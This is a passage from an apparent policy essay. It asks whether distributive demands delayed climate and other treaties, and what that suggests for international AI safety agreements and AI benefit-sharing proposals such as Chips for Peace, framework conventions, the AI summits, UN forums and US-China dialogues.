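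Nobody has measured T and c for a real treaty in the same units, but their ratio gives a rough ordering of the cases. The ozone fund cost the United States little compared with the benefits it expected from the treaty, and the argument lasted about a year. The industrial states lost almost nothing by staying out of the Law of the Sea convention, and most of them waited twelve years. In the climate talks the sums are large and recur every year, while much of the harm from delay falls on later governments or on countries that are not being asked to pay. These cases fit the model, but one could tell a similar story about almost any outcome after the fact.

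A better test would be whether agreement comes sooner when delay does more harm. In *Who Adjusts and When?*, Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006) found in a large sample of countries that governments are more likely to stabilise their finances in a crisis, after a change of government, or when one party governs with a large majority. The climate talks have no equivalent of a strong government, and their crises seldom hit the countries that would have to pay. Typhoon Haiyan devastated the Philippines in 2013, but it did not make waiting more expensive for Norway or the United States.

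### Countries that gain from delay

The war of attrition model applies only to parties that lose by waiting, and oil exporters may gain by it. Depledge, De Pryck and Roberts (2023), in *Decades of Systematic Obstructionism*, put oil and gas at half of Saudi Arabia's GDP and 70% of its export income, and argue that its government sees strong climate action as a greater threat than climate change. For such a country, c (the loss from waiting) is negative, and no transfer that donors would consider is large enough to change its position.

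Joanna Depledge had already described this conduct in *Striving for No* (2008) as systematic obstructionism, meaning "the sustained and aggressive use of obstructionist tactics over time". Saudi delegates object to late meetings, missing translations and the status of documents. They also refuse progress on one subject until there is progress on another, often one that other countries find unacceptable. Depledge and colleagues report a count by the researcher Morten Flisnes of 45 acts of obstruction by Saudi Arabia from 2012 to 2018, in open meetings alone. The count would be more useful alongside the same count for other countries. It also doesn't measure how much delay each act caused, since one refusal can stop a whole text while repeating a demand may only waste an afternoon.

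Some of this obstruction took the form of distributive demands. In the 1990s Saudi Arabia asked for compensation for the oil it would not sell, and it has since asked for help in diversifying its economy. *Bargaining in the Saudi bazaar* (Luomi, 2009) lists compensation and technology among four Saudi aims, along with protecting oil revenue and avoiding commitments. According to Depledge and colleagues, Saudi negotiators tied the demand for compensation to the vulnerable countries' request for adaptation money. Donors did not want to pay oil exporters for lost sales, so the vulnerable countries also waited longer for their money.

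The two kinds of demand differ in whether payment would end the objection. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol within two years of getting the fund they had demanded. Saudi Arabia has opposed strong texts on fossil fuels whatever was on offer, and it seems unlikely to stop. Anyone who adds up all the demands for money in the climate talks will therefore blame poor countries' claims for some delays that oil exporters wanted for their own reasons.

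The two causes also reinforce each other. Depledge and colleagues think other developing countries often tolerate Saudi tactics because rich countries have broken so many promises. The tactics also take pressure off some developing countries. If broken promises are the reason, a donor that paid on time would make obstruction harder, though it would not change the Saudi position. But obstruction has not prevented every agreement. Saudi Arabia resisted the 1.5°C goal in Paris, and the parties adopted it anyway, but only in a weaker form, as a limit to pursue.

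### Losers at home

The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020) that the main conflict is within countries. A climate policy creates losers, such as coal companies and their workers, and winners, such as firms that sell clean technology. What a government does abroad depends largely on which side has more power at home.

Since 2001, every change of party in the White House has changed the American position on climate treaties, while poor countries' demands have stayed much the same. A treaty without climate finance therefore probably would not have kept the United States in. The finance demands still helped American opponents of the treaties, who could present a domestic dispute as a dispute with foreigners.

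This explanation works less well for disputes in which a country's position stayed the same after its government changed, because the objection was to the claim itself. American negotiators rejected liability for climate damage under both Democrats and Republicans. European governments with strong climate laws at home also refused a facility for loss and damage in 2021.

### Free riding

Every country benefits from emission cuts made anywhere, whether or not it makes its own. Each is therefore tempted to leave the cuts to others, which economists call free riding. Many treaty scholars see this as the main reason climate agreements are weak. Free riding would make them weak even if all countries were equally rich.

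Aklin and Mildenberger found less evidence that free riding shapes climate policy than the theory's popularity suggests. If governments mainly worried about free riders, they would do less when others dropped out. But most Annex I countries ratified Kyoto after the United States withdrew, and the EU went on cutting emissions under its own laws. They also point out that many supposed cases of free riding would look the same if domestic opponents of climate policy had won. A government that complains about China's emissions, for example, may be worried about free riding or may be protecting its own steel industry.

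Free riding remains a good explanation for weak agreements such as the one reached in Paris. It explains stalled agreements less well, because a government that plans to leave the work to others can sign a weak treaty on time. Several of the pledges that countries listed in 2010 came close to this. The Montreal Protocol's trade bans reduced free riding, which is another reason payments worked quickly there.

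### The consensus rule

The consensus rule makes obstruction easy, so voting might have prevented much of the delay. In Copenhagen, a vote would at least have let the conference adopt the accord.

Voting is less useful when the objectors are the countries that must pay, because governments that dislike a text adopted by vote can stay out, as industrial states did with the Law of the Sea convention. *Borrowing the Rulebook*, by Zaki, Wabnitz and Ryfisch, recommends that the new UN tax convention use consensus where possible and majority votes to break a deadlock. This would help against a few determined objectors, but the ozone fund's double majority is a better model for disputes over money.

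Zaki and colleagues also say that the Copenhagen talks failed partly because countries saw emission cuts imposed from above as an attack on their sovereignty. That was a serious obstacle to a binding treaty, but it doesn't explain why the parties didn't adopt the accord, which let every country choose its own target.

### Dividing up the late years

As a rough estimate, domestic politics accounts for most of the three years or so that the American exit delayed Kyoto, though the exemption made it much easier for the United States to refuse.

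The dispute over the lists probably caused at least half of the six-year delay between Copenhagen and Paris. Without it, the parties could have used 2010 and 2011 to write rules for pledges they had already made. The rest of the delay came from the American Senate, China's unwillingness to name a peak year for its emissions, and the time it takes nearly 200 governments to write a treaty. Fearon lists complexity and the search for support at home among the ordinary causes of delay, and climate treaties involve a lot of both.

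The climate talks have lost many days to arguments over money, and occasionally most of a session's formal agenda, but climate finance alone can't be shown to have delayed any treaty by a year. The clearest delays from disputes over shares were outside the climate talks, in the Law of the Sea convention and the Pandemic Agreement. These are judgements, because we can't observe how the talks would have gone without the disputes.

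### Unequal players in the laboratory

Researchers can at least repeat a simplified version of the problem. For *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues had 240 students in Magdeburg play a game in groups of six. Each student started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group had paid in €120 by the end, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, there was a 50% chance that they would all lose it.

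The computer made the payments in the first three rounds. In half of the groups it took €2 a round from everyone. In the others it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the other three. This left three "rich" players with €40 and three "poor" players with €28 when they began choosing their own payments. The rich players had more because they had contributed nothing, which was meant to resemble countries that grew rich while emitting freely. The common account held €36 in every group at that point. Some groups could also make nonbinding pledges about future payments after rounds three and seven.

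| Starting position | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 of 10 groups reached €120 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Splitting the remaining payments equally was unattractive to the poor players because it left them no better off, on average, than paying nothing more and risking a loss. A poor player who paid €2 in each of the last seven rounds would end with €14 if the group succeeded. If nobody paid anything more, that player would have an even chance of keeping €28, or €14 on average. A rich player would end with €26 by paying €2 a round and would average €20 by gambling. The poor could therefore gain from the group's success only if they paid less than the rich from then on.

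In the unequal groups that succeeded, the rich made up the difference, and rich and poor players had each paid about €20 by the end. In those that failed, the rich had paid an average of €12.83 each and the poor €18.17. The early rounds were especially important. In the first free round, rich players put in an average of €3.17 in successful groups and €2.06 in failing groups. In a questionnaire afterwards, 90% of the poor players but only 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should pay more.

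There were only ten groups of each kind. Even if inequality made no difference, a gap as large as five successes against two would appear about one time in six. Later experiments have produced mixed results. In *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, groups with unequal starting money reached their target less often, mainly because players paid too much or too little in the first rounds. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, groups reached the target in all 24 games with equal money and all 26 with unequal money. Players in that experiment got their unequal sums at random, so the rich had not become rich by leaving earlier payments to the poor. That may matter, because a player who feels cheated has a reason besides money to refuse to contribute.

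Tavoni and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to climate policy, where nobody knows the exact threshold and the damage is gradual. The players were also students, who did not have to persuade a parliament. The experiment supports the limited claim that when poor players gain little from success on equal terms, an early payment by the rich helps the group succeed. Pledges helped nearly as much, though, and cost nothing to make. The players largely kept their pledges, whereas the governments that promised $100 billion a year by 2020 missed that deadline.

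### Should a treaty leave redistribution out?

In *Climate Change Justice* (2010), Eric Posner and David Weisbach, law professors at the University of Chicago, accept that rich countries ought to help poor ones, but they think climate treaties should not be a means of redistribution. They argue that because states join treaties voluntarily, a treaty will work only if every state expects to be better off with it than without it. They call this condition International Paretianism.

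They also think that climate policy is a bad way to help the poor. Money for a wind farm may do less for a poor family than the same money spent on health care, and a lenient emission target benefits a country's factory owners as well as its farmers. They consider past emissions an unreliable guide to who owes what, since many of the people responsible are dead or did not know they were doing harm. They think governments should cut emissions at the lowest cost and help poor countries by whatever means work best.

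The philosopher Henry Shue had argued the opposite in *The Unavoidability of Justice* (1992), while governments were still drafting the convention. He reasoned that rich countries need the cooperation of poor ones and cannot expect it on terms that ignore their poverty. A country without money for clinics has good reason to refuse to spend more on cleaner power. Shue also objected to using a country's poverty to get a better bargain from it, because that would add a new injustice to an existing one.

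In *A Climate of Injustice* (2006), J. Timmons Roberts and Bradley Parks emphasize trust. Poor countries come to the climate talks with experience of colonial rule, debt and unequal trade, and they suspect that a climate treaty is another way of holding them back. They may then reject even a deal that would benefit them. On this view, countries cannot negotiate about the climate first and fairness afterwards, because the suspicion comes from outside the climate talks.

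Posner and Weisbach are right that a treaty is limited by what the payers will accept. The industrial states refused to join the Law of the Sea convention until the duties they disliked were removed, and rich countries accepted a fund for loss and damage only when it contained no obligation to pay. Their condition still allows payments. The ozone fund meets it because the donors expected to gain much more from China's and India's membership than they paid. But the condition doesn't settle who should pay whom. It would allow a treaty in which countries threatened by rising seas paid large emitters to stop emitting, and it is hard to imagine the small islands signing that.

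Shue is right that poor countries can refuse, and some have done so effectively. Developing countries kept binding limits out of the Berlin Mandate, China and India stayed out of the ozone treaty until they had their fund, and Indonesia withheld its virus samples. In each case they had something that richer countries needed. Countries with less to withhold have often accepted terms they considered unfair. The African Group, the least developed countries and the small islands all wanted to adopt the Copenhagen Accord, and most poor countries let the Baku goal pass. Whether poor states sign a deal seems to depend at least as much on their alternatives as on its fairness.

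The argument about trust is harder to test. Developed countries delivered the promised $100 billion late. Developing countries therefore had a reason to doubt later offers, and they have mentioned the delay in nearly every negotiation since. But the gap that Castro and Kammerer measured between the two groups already existed at the first COP, long before the money was late. Older grievances could explain that early gap, as Roberts and Parks would expect, but so could material interest.

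Separate aid also has a poor record. In 1970 the UN General Assembly set rich countries a target of giving 0.7% of their national income in aid, and most have never reached it. A poor country that agreed to leave money out of the climate treaty would have to rely on the same donors, without the treaty to bargain with. Including money in a treaty doesn't guarantee payment either, as the fund for loss and damage shows.

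## What AI proposals and negotiations say about sharing benefits

Writers on AI governance disagree, as the climate scholars did, about whether one treaty should cover both safety and redistribution. Some want to offer a share of AI's benefits to states that accept safety rules. Others would put benefit sharing in a separate agreement or leave it out. Governments have discussed both subjects at the same meetings for three years but have accepted almost no binding obligations on either.

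The proposed safety agreements would mostly restrict the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and only a few countries host companies that build them. In January 2025 these were chiefly the United States and China, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute. Most other countries would accept limits on something they do not have yet, as India did when it joined the ozone treaty before most Indians owned a refrigerator.

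### Three things to share

Dennis and colleagues distinguish three things that frontier states or their companies could share. The first is the resources for building AI, such as computing power, data, training methods and skilled people. The second is access to finished systems. A company can give access through an app or an online interface, or it can publish a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. The third is money, for example through higher foreign aid, a global fund or shares in AI companies.

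Money could also come from company pledges. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise now to give away part of any future profits above a very high level, such as 1% of world economic output. OpenAI had a similar arrangement until October 2025. It capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its non-profit parent.

The same report raises the possibility that governments don't need to do anything, because AI may spread through ordinary trade. The price of using AI models has fallen quickly, and people in more than 150 countries have downloaded free ones. But moderate monthly use of one leading model, which cost about $18 at the time, amounted to 9% of average monthly income in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Free models also affect bargaining, because a government has little reason to accept inspections in return for a model it can download for nothing.

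Supporters of benefit sharing have different motives. Some want faster growth in poor countries, and others want those countries to be able to build and regulate AI for themselves. Frontier states may want allies, customers and influence. Only some of these motives concern safety, so a government can favour benefit sharing but be indifferent to a safety treaty. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, lists the equitable sharing of benefits as one of four functions of global AI governance, separate from common norms and standards.

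### Access in return for safety rules

Conditional benefit sharing means offering benefits only to states that accept agreed rules. Dennis and colleagues call this a "Grand Bargain" and see it as a remedy for free riding on common safety standards. Countries with small AI industries may also fear that the rules would stop them from catching up.

Suppose joining an AI safety agreement costs a country $200 million a year in audits and lost business, while other states' restraint protects it whether it joins or not. It will stay out unless membership brings benefits worth more than $200 million a year that outsiders cannot get.

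Sharing benefits could also make a race between states less dangerous. A country that expects a share of the winner's gains has less reason to cut corners on safety in order to win. However, sharing the technology could make the race more dangerous, because a country that was too far behind to compete might then join. On this reasoning, money is safer to share than technical knowledge.

The best-known plan for such a bargain is *Chips for Peace* (2024) by Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who used to work at OpenAI and helped write the Windfall Clause. The plan is named after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Members would make three commitments. They would regulate their own frontier AI to a common standard aimed at catastrophic risks. The states that gain most from AI would pay for programmes that spread the benefits, especially to poorer members. Members would also work together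 to keep advanced chips, large-scale cloud computing and dangerous models from states outside the agreement.

The United States and its allies could enforce this because they contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of its supply. Like the ozone treaty, the plan combines help for members with restrictions on outsiders, and O'Keefe presents the help as compensation for the burden of regulation. He thinks recipients should choose the form of help, such as subsidised use of models, reserved computing capacity, training or cash.

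He also warns that a state could take the benefits and then leave. How serious this is depends on what the state received.

| What a member receives | If it breaks the safety rules |
|---|---|
| Use of a model on a foreign company's servers | The company can cut it off at once |
| Reserved capacity in a foreign data centre | The provider can cut it off at once |
| Yearly payments | Later payments stop, but earlier ones stay |
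| Chips delivered to the country | Hard to recover, and remote controls on chips are unproven |
| Model weights | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Training for engineers | The skills stay |

The benefits that are easiest to withdraw also leave a country most dependent. Dennis and colleagues point out that a country that has planned around foreign AI could end up worse off than before if the supplier breaks its promise. Donors will therefore prefer the benefits in the top rows of the table, and governments that want their own AI industry will prefer those in the bottom rows. O'Keefe wants sharing to be "empowering to recipient states and robust to their defection", but he considers achieving both an open problem.

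O'Keefe expects the plan to compete with "more laissez-faire" technological aid from China. A country that can get a good model from a Chinese company without accepting audits has less reason to accept audits in exchange for an American model. American health deals weaken the proposed pandemic exchange in much the same way.

### The nuclear bargain

O'Keefe loosely based his plan on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the treaty confirms their "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy, and all members agree to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. The five members that had tested a nuclear weapon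 before 1967 also promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

The demand for civilian help did not delay the treaty much. The United States and the Soviet Union presented matching drafts in August 1967. Mexico and other countries wanted the treaty to make this help a duty as well as a right, and the two powers strengthened the text over the following months. They could do this at little expense because the treaty names no sum and creates no fund. The IAEA's technical aid still depends on voluntary contributions, and O'Keefe acknowledges that some developing countries feel it has fallen short of what they were promised.

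The NPT has about 190 members, more than almost any other arms treaty. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, received civilian help and then left. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. That test is the obvious precedent for O'Keefe's worry about defection, although India had broken no promise under the NPT.

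It is uncertain how much the civilian help contributed to the NPT's success. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Several discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for an international body to control dangerous nuclear activities. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. In their view, the NPT became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. On this account, the two leading states agreed first, and civilian help made it easier for others to join. The treaty also gave many of those others a reason to join by reducing the chance that a neighbour would get the bomb.

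Hatz also reports the objection that a club of advanced states may deepen the divide between countries with the technology and those without it, as critics say of the nuclear treaty. AI also differs from nuclear technology. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but anyone can copy a model's weights onto a hard drive, and AI has far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium.

### Separate agreements for safety and sharing

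Other proposals would let countries agree on safety rules without first settling how to share benefits. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), published by a Canadian think tank, borrows the structure of the climate treaties, in which a framework convention sets general aims and later protocols set detailed duties. The AI convention would have three aims: sharing AI's benefits, reducing its global risks and making legitimate decisions about its future. Benefit sharing and safety could each have a separate protocol.

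They want the safety protocol first, because the risks are severe and could arrive within a few years. It could sort AI systems into four levels:

- Low-risk systems need no international rules.
- Higher-risk systems need a licence based on common safety standards.
- Very high-risk systems may be built and run only in a joint international laboratory.
- Systems that pose an extreme risk to humanity are banned until adequate safety measures exist.

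A core group of countries could start the sharing protocol, though it should eventually bind all countries. In this design, a dispute over money could delay the protocol while the safety rules stay in force.

The same writers make an argument that is in tension with this order. They think states and companies are more likely to accept redistribution, and to honour it, if they commit before the gains arrive. If governments wait to agree on sharing until after a safety protocol, the gains may already have arrived. The seabed talks partly support this argument, because the 1994 revision kept the promise to share future royalties but dropped the duties to hand over money and technology in advance.

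Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, also favour a framework convention, with a wide scope but specific obligations only on issues where states already agree. Benefit sharing could then be one of the general aims without blocking the rest. The weakness for a poorer country is that it might accept real duties on safety in return for a promise of further talks, which is roughly what Article 12 of the Pandemic Agreement was written to avoid.

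*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier treaty proposals and puts forward a more limited "conditional AI safety treaty" that does not address inequality. The condition concerns safety, not benefits. Any developer that used more than a set amount of computation to train a model would have to pass audits of the model, its security and the company's management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

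Thresholds are usually a count of arithmetic operations, and those in the proposals Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold difference. A high threshold would affect only a few companies in frontier states, while a low one would reach universities and small firms in many countries, and those countries would then have more reason to ask for something in return. Scholefield and colleagues set aside global inequality, along with harm to jobs and the environment, because the proposals do not directly apply to these subjects. They call the subjects important and do not cite the climate talks as a reason for leaving them out.

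By contrast, *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, a December 2025 paper by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues at Oxford and elsewhere, includes safety in its definition of AI benefit sharing, which is the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". The framework has three parts: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. The paper also sets out what receiving countries need to have in place first.

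O'Keefe reaches a similar combination by starting with the leverage that the United States and its allies have over chips and asking what would make their rules acceptable. Adan and colleagues start instead with the people whom AI development may leave out. Two of their co-authors, Wiaterek and Snoeij, had already argued in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025) that rivalry between the United States and China strongly affects who receives AI's benefits. If so, governments may reward a country for taking sides when they should reward it for following safety rules.

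### The climate principle as a model for AI

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) recommends one of the central principles of the climate talks, whereas most people who bring the talks into the AI debate do so as a warning. The report is from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation headquartered in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, which is dated November 2025 and appeared as a preprint a year later.

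An appendix matches problems in AI governance with solutions from other treaties. It lists the climate convention's principle of common but differentiated responsibilities twice, first as a model for talks in which every country takes part, and then as a model for dividing duties according to each country's development, technological capacity and ability to govern AI. The leading AI states and companies would assess and control the risks of frontier models, and the people those models affect would have a say in supervising them. According to the paper, developing countries now bear heavy compliance burdens but have hardly any influence on the rules.

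They also want AI development funds, set up through the UN and development banks, and debt relief for countries that meet agreed targets. They cite the Global Environment Facility, the first channel for the climate convention's grants, as a precedent. In the same document they ask for joint testing of frontier models and for emergency procedures that would let countries suspend dangerous research together. They would run all of this through the UN, so they don't propose dealing with safety first.

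If duties were divided by technological capacity, a country would take on more as it caught up, unlike under the climate convention's fixed lists. China would be among the states with the heaviest duties, though it has kept its developing-country status in the climate talks. The Chinese government has not said it would accept this for AI, and the report represents the views of its contributors, not of any government.

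The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* also draws on climate, nuclear and health agreements and reaches a similar position on duties. It argues that AI safety needs broad cooperation, but that this must not reduce the accountability of the leading developers and their states. This position is close to the climate principle but does not include the financial support.

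### Who doubts that sharing can work

Dennis and colleagues take benefit sharing seriously but also raise the most detailed doubts about it, in a section on the possibility that it is "intractable". Governments would have to send resources abroad or tax their most valuable companies. Companies would have to give up profits while trying to pay for the next model, and a single training run may need $1 billion worth of computing by 2027. No court can force a state to keep a promise to share benefits, and potential recipients know that only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target in 2023.

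Some kinds of help may also be useless without others. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, so free use of a model would not help them until someone paid to connect them.

No one has agreed on how to divide the benefits either. Suppose a fund has $10 billion to distribute. Equal shares for the 193 UN members would come to about $52 million each. Equal shares per person would give India about $1.8 billion and Tuvalu, with roughly 10,000 people, about $12,000. Dennis and colleagues ask which of these rules would be fair, or whether the poorest countries should come first. Each answer would cause disagreement among recipients, as the reserved share in the loss and damage fund has.

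They conclude that interested governments should start now with cheap and safe forms of sharing, such as digital infrastructure, and discuss the more ambitious forms in a dedicated forum. They do not go so far as to say that benefit sharing would delay a safety agreement. The full warning, that linking the two would slow an AI deal as a similar link slowed the climate talks, has to be pieced together from several works.

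Dennis and colleagues argue that sharing requires sacrifices and promises that are hard to enforce. The World Internet Conference report strongly favours sharing, but it observes that advanced countries care most about competition and security while developing ones care most about access and growth, which makes coordination harder. Villalobos and Maas advise writing specific duties only where states converge. The claim that a treaty should not be the place for redistribution comes from the climate debate, above all from Posner and Weisbach. None of these points shows that linking benefit sharing to an AI agreement would delay it by years, and the writers closest to AI mostly conclude instead that the sharing must be well designed.

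### Four summits

The record of negotiations is short. Governments began holding AI summits in 2023, and each had a broader agenda than the last.

| Summit | What it said about development | What it added on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU recognised the risk of catastrophic harm |
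| Seoul, May 2024 | Made "inclusivity" one of three themes, beside safety and innovation | 16 companies promised to set limits for severe risks and not to develop or deploy models that exceed them |
| Paris, February 2025 | Put wider access to AI first among its priorities | No new commitments |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Gave one of seven working groups the task of spreading AI resources | Gave another group safe and trusted AI, but produced no binding duties |

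At first sight the table supports the warning, since discussion of development grew while new safety commitments stopped. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity". A summit lasts only a few days, so a host that spends time on jobs, culture and the environment has less left for discussing dangerous models.

But no country in Paris made a safety commitment conditional on payment. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. The American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked excessive regulation in his speech, and the British government said the text was unclear on global governance and did too little on national security. Fewer development goals in the statement would not have changed Vance's position on regulation. A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration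 that focused even more on development. They could all accept it probably mainly because it was voluntary and required very little of them.

The earlier safety declarations from Bletchley and Seoul weren't binding either, and they combined safety with development goals, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines. The summits therefore show how an agenda can drift, but not what happens when states bargain over duties they would have to carry out.

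The first binding international treaty on AI offers a rough comparison. In spring 2022 the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 European states, began work on a convention about AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States from outside Europe also took part in the talks, which lasted about two years according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), a study by the Berlin think tank GPPi.

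The convention contains no fund and no duty to share technology, and it was finished quickly. Its terms were still weakened. Governments may decide how to apply its principles to private companies, a flexibility the United States had pressed for, and they need not apply them to national security. The convention is weak evidence for the effect of leaving out redistribution, since few poor countries took part in the negotiations and could ask for it.

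### The UN, China and the two frontier states

UN discussions of AI have covered both money and safety from the start. In 2024, the General Assembly adopted two AI resolutions without a vote. The United States proposed one on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and its full title includes "for sustainable development". China proposed the other, on building AI capacity. According to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the American resolution invites companies and other groups to contribute to governance, while the Chinese one calls on states to include capacity-building in national policy. The resolutions are not binding, and neither delayed the other.

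A UN advisory body proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a global fund for AI in September 2024. Governments agreed that month to create the panel and the dialogue. For the fund, they only asked the secretary-general to suggest voluntary ways to pay for AI capacity in developing countries. This weakened the demand for money, but the panel and the dialogue went ahead without waiting for it to be met.

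In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set the terms of its scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026. The Dialogue's subjects include safe AI and the gaps in countries' AI capacity. It is a forum for discussion with no mandate to write a treaty, so it could draw more political attention to both subjects but could not by itself oblige countries to act on either.

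In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) listed the unequal distribution of AI's benefits first among three challenges. It recommended a roadmap with annexes that governments could negotiate and carry out. Whether one annex could take effect before the others would matter a great deal, because the Pandemic Agreement cannot open for signature while its annex is missing.

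The UN dialogue has wider participation than the earlier forums. Only seven countries had joined all seven of the main AI governance initiatives that the UN advisory body counted, and 118 had joined none. The World Internet Conference report uses these figures to argue that most developing countries have had no chance to shape the rules. Some may also have stayed out because, without an AI industry, they saw little to gain from declarations about frontier models.

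China's proposals combine development and safety. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 names shared benefits as a basic principle, as Dennis and colleagues report, and promises help with AI infrastructure in poorer countries. A declaration in Shanghai followed in 2024, then an action plan and a proposal for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025. These texts also call for testing, risk assessment and human control. But they don't make Chinese help conditional on any safety standard that outsiders could check, a condition O'Keefe considers essential. As a result, development demands have entered China's diplomacy easily, while its safety language has expanded without adding international duties.

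American offers have been modest by comparison. The Biden administration announced a partnership with $100 million for AI capacity in developing countries. Trump administration officials have mainly presented exports of American AI as a way to counter Chinese influence. Neither administration asked recipients for commitments on frontier safety in return, though most recipients would have had little ability to break them.

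The newest forum has only two members, the United States and China. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for warnings about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. This was a small gain for safety, since rivals that can report accidents to each other are less likely to mistake them for attacks. Countries without frontier AI are not members, so they cannot use the forum to ask for a share of the benefits. The most likely dispute over distribution is between the two governments, because China objects to American restrictions on its purchases of advanced chips.

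## Where the climate warning fits AI and where it does not

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, did not mention either side offering money or technology in return, and no other country had to consent. The climate warning about distributive demands hardly applies to an agreement like this one.

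Two states can be slow to agree even without any such demand. In September the United States and China announced a channel for warnings about AI incidents. Two months later they had agreed only in principle to explore one, and its scope was still unclear, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* in The Straits Times.

### How many states must agree

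A climate treaty without India or Brazil would leave out significant emissions, but an agreement on frontier AI could do without both countries for now. In *After Paris*, Perlo (2025) considers it unlikely that India, Russia or Brazil will ever dominate AI in the way that they contribute to emissions. If the United States and China agreed to test every very large model before release, most of the benefit would remain even if other governments refused. The nuclear treaty began in a similar way, with matching drafts from the two superpowers.

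The climate warning fits AI better if the rules have to hold everywhere. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a "weakest link" problem, in which unsafe development in any country could endanger all the others, much as a disease outbreak can. It also warns of "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with lighter rules. A country hosting those developers could then ask for something in exchange for tightening its rules.

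American officials already treat some outside countries as possible gaps in their chip controls. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a rule of 16 November requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in data centres abroad. Washington could do this without a treaty with the five countries only because it controls the chips.

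Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make outsiders matter sooner. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI first released a model of that type. Later that year, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, though the lag may have changed since. In March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in a ranking based on users' votes. That figure is from Stanford University's AI Index, as cited in *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Users' votes don't measure dangerous abilities, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

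If a new model can help an amateur attack a power grid, and a free model can do the same a few months later, every country with enough computing power to run the free model affects the risk. In October 2026 the American government ordered its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, but it cannot remove copies from computers elsewhere.

Despite the short lag, an agreement could start without the consent of 190 governments. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models, so Beijing and Washington could together limit the release of dangerous weights. This would only buy time, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling and a third country could eventually train such a model itself. The agreement would therefore have to gain members, and each new member could ask what it would get for joining.

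### An exempted rival

Perlo's version of the climate warning concerns rivalry more than aid, and is based on China's exemption under Kyoto. The American grievance outlasted the treaty, and in 2023 the House of Representatives unanimously passed the "PRC Is Not a Developing Country Act". Perlo thinks the negotiators of the 1990s were too optimistic about what was politically possible in the United States, and he wants AI negotiators to avoid the same mistake.

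An AI agreement with lighter duties for China would probably meet the same opposition, and with better reason. A Chinese steelmaker without an emission limit could undersell an American one, but a Chinese AI company without a safety limit might overtake its American rivals and give its government a lead it could use in war. Perlo recognises that the quarrel over China's status in the climate talks never involved such security fears.

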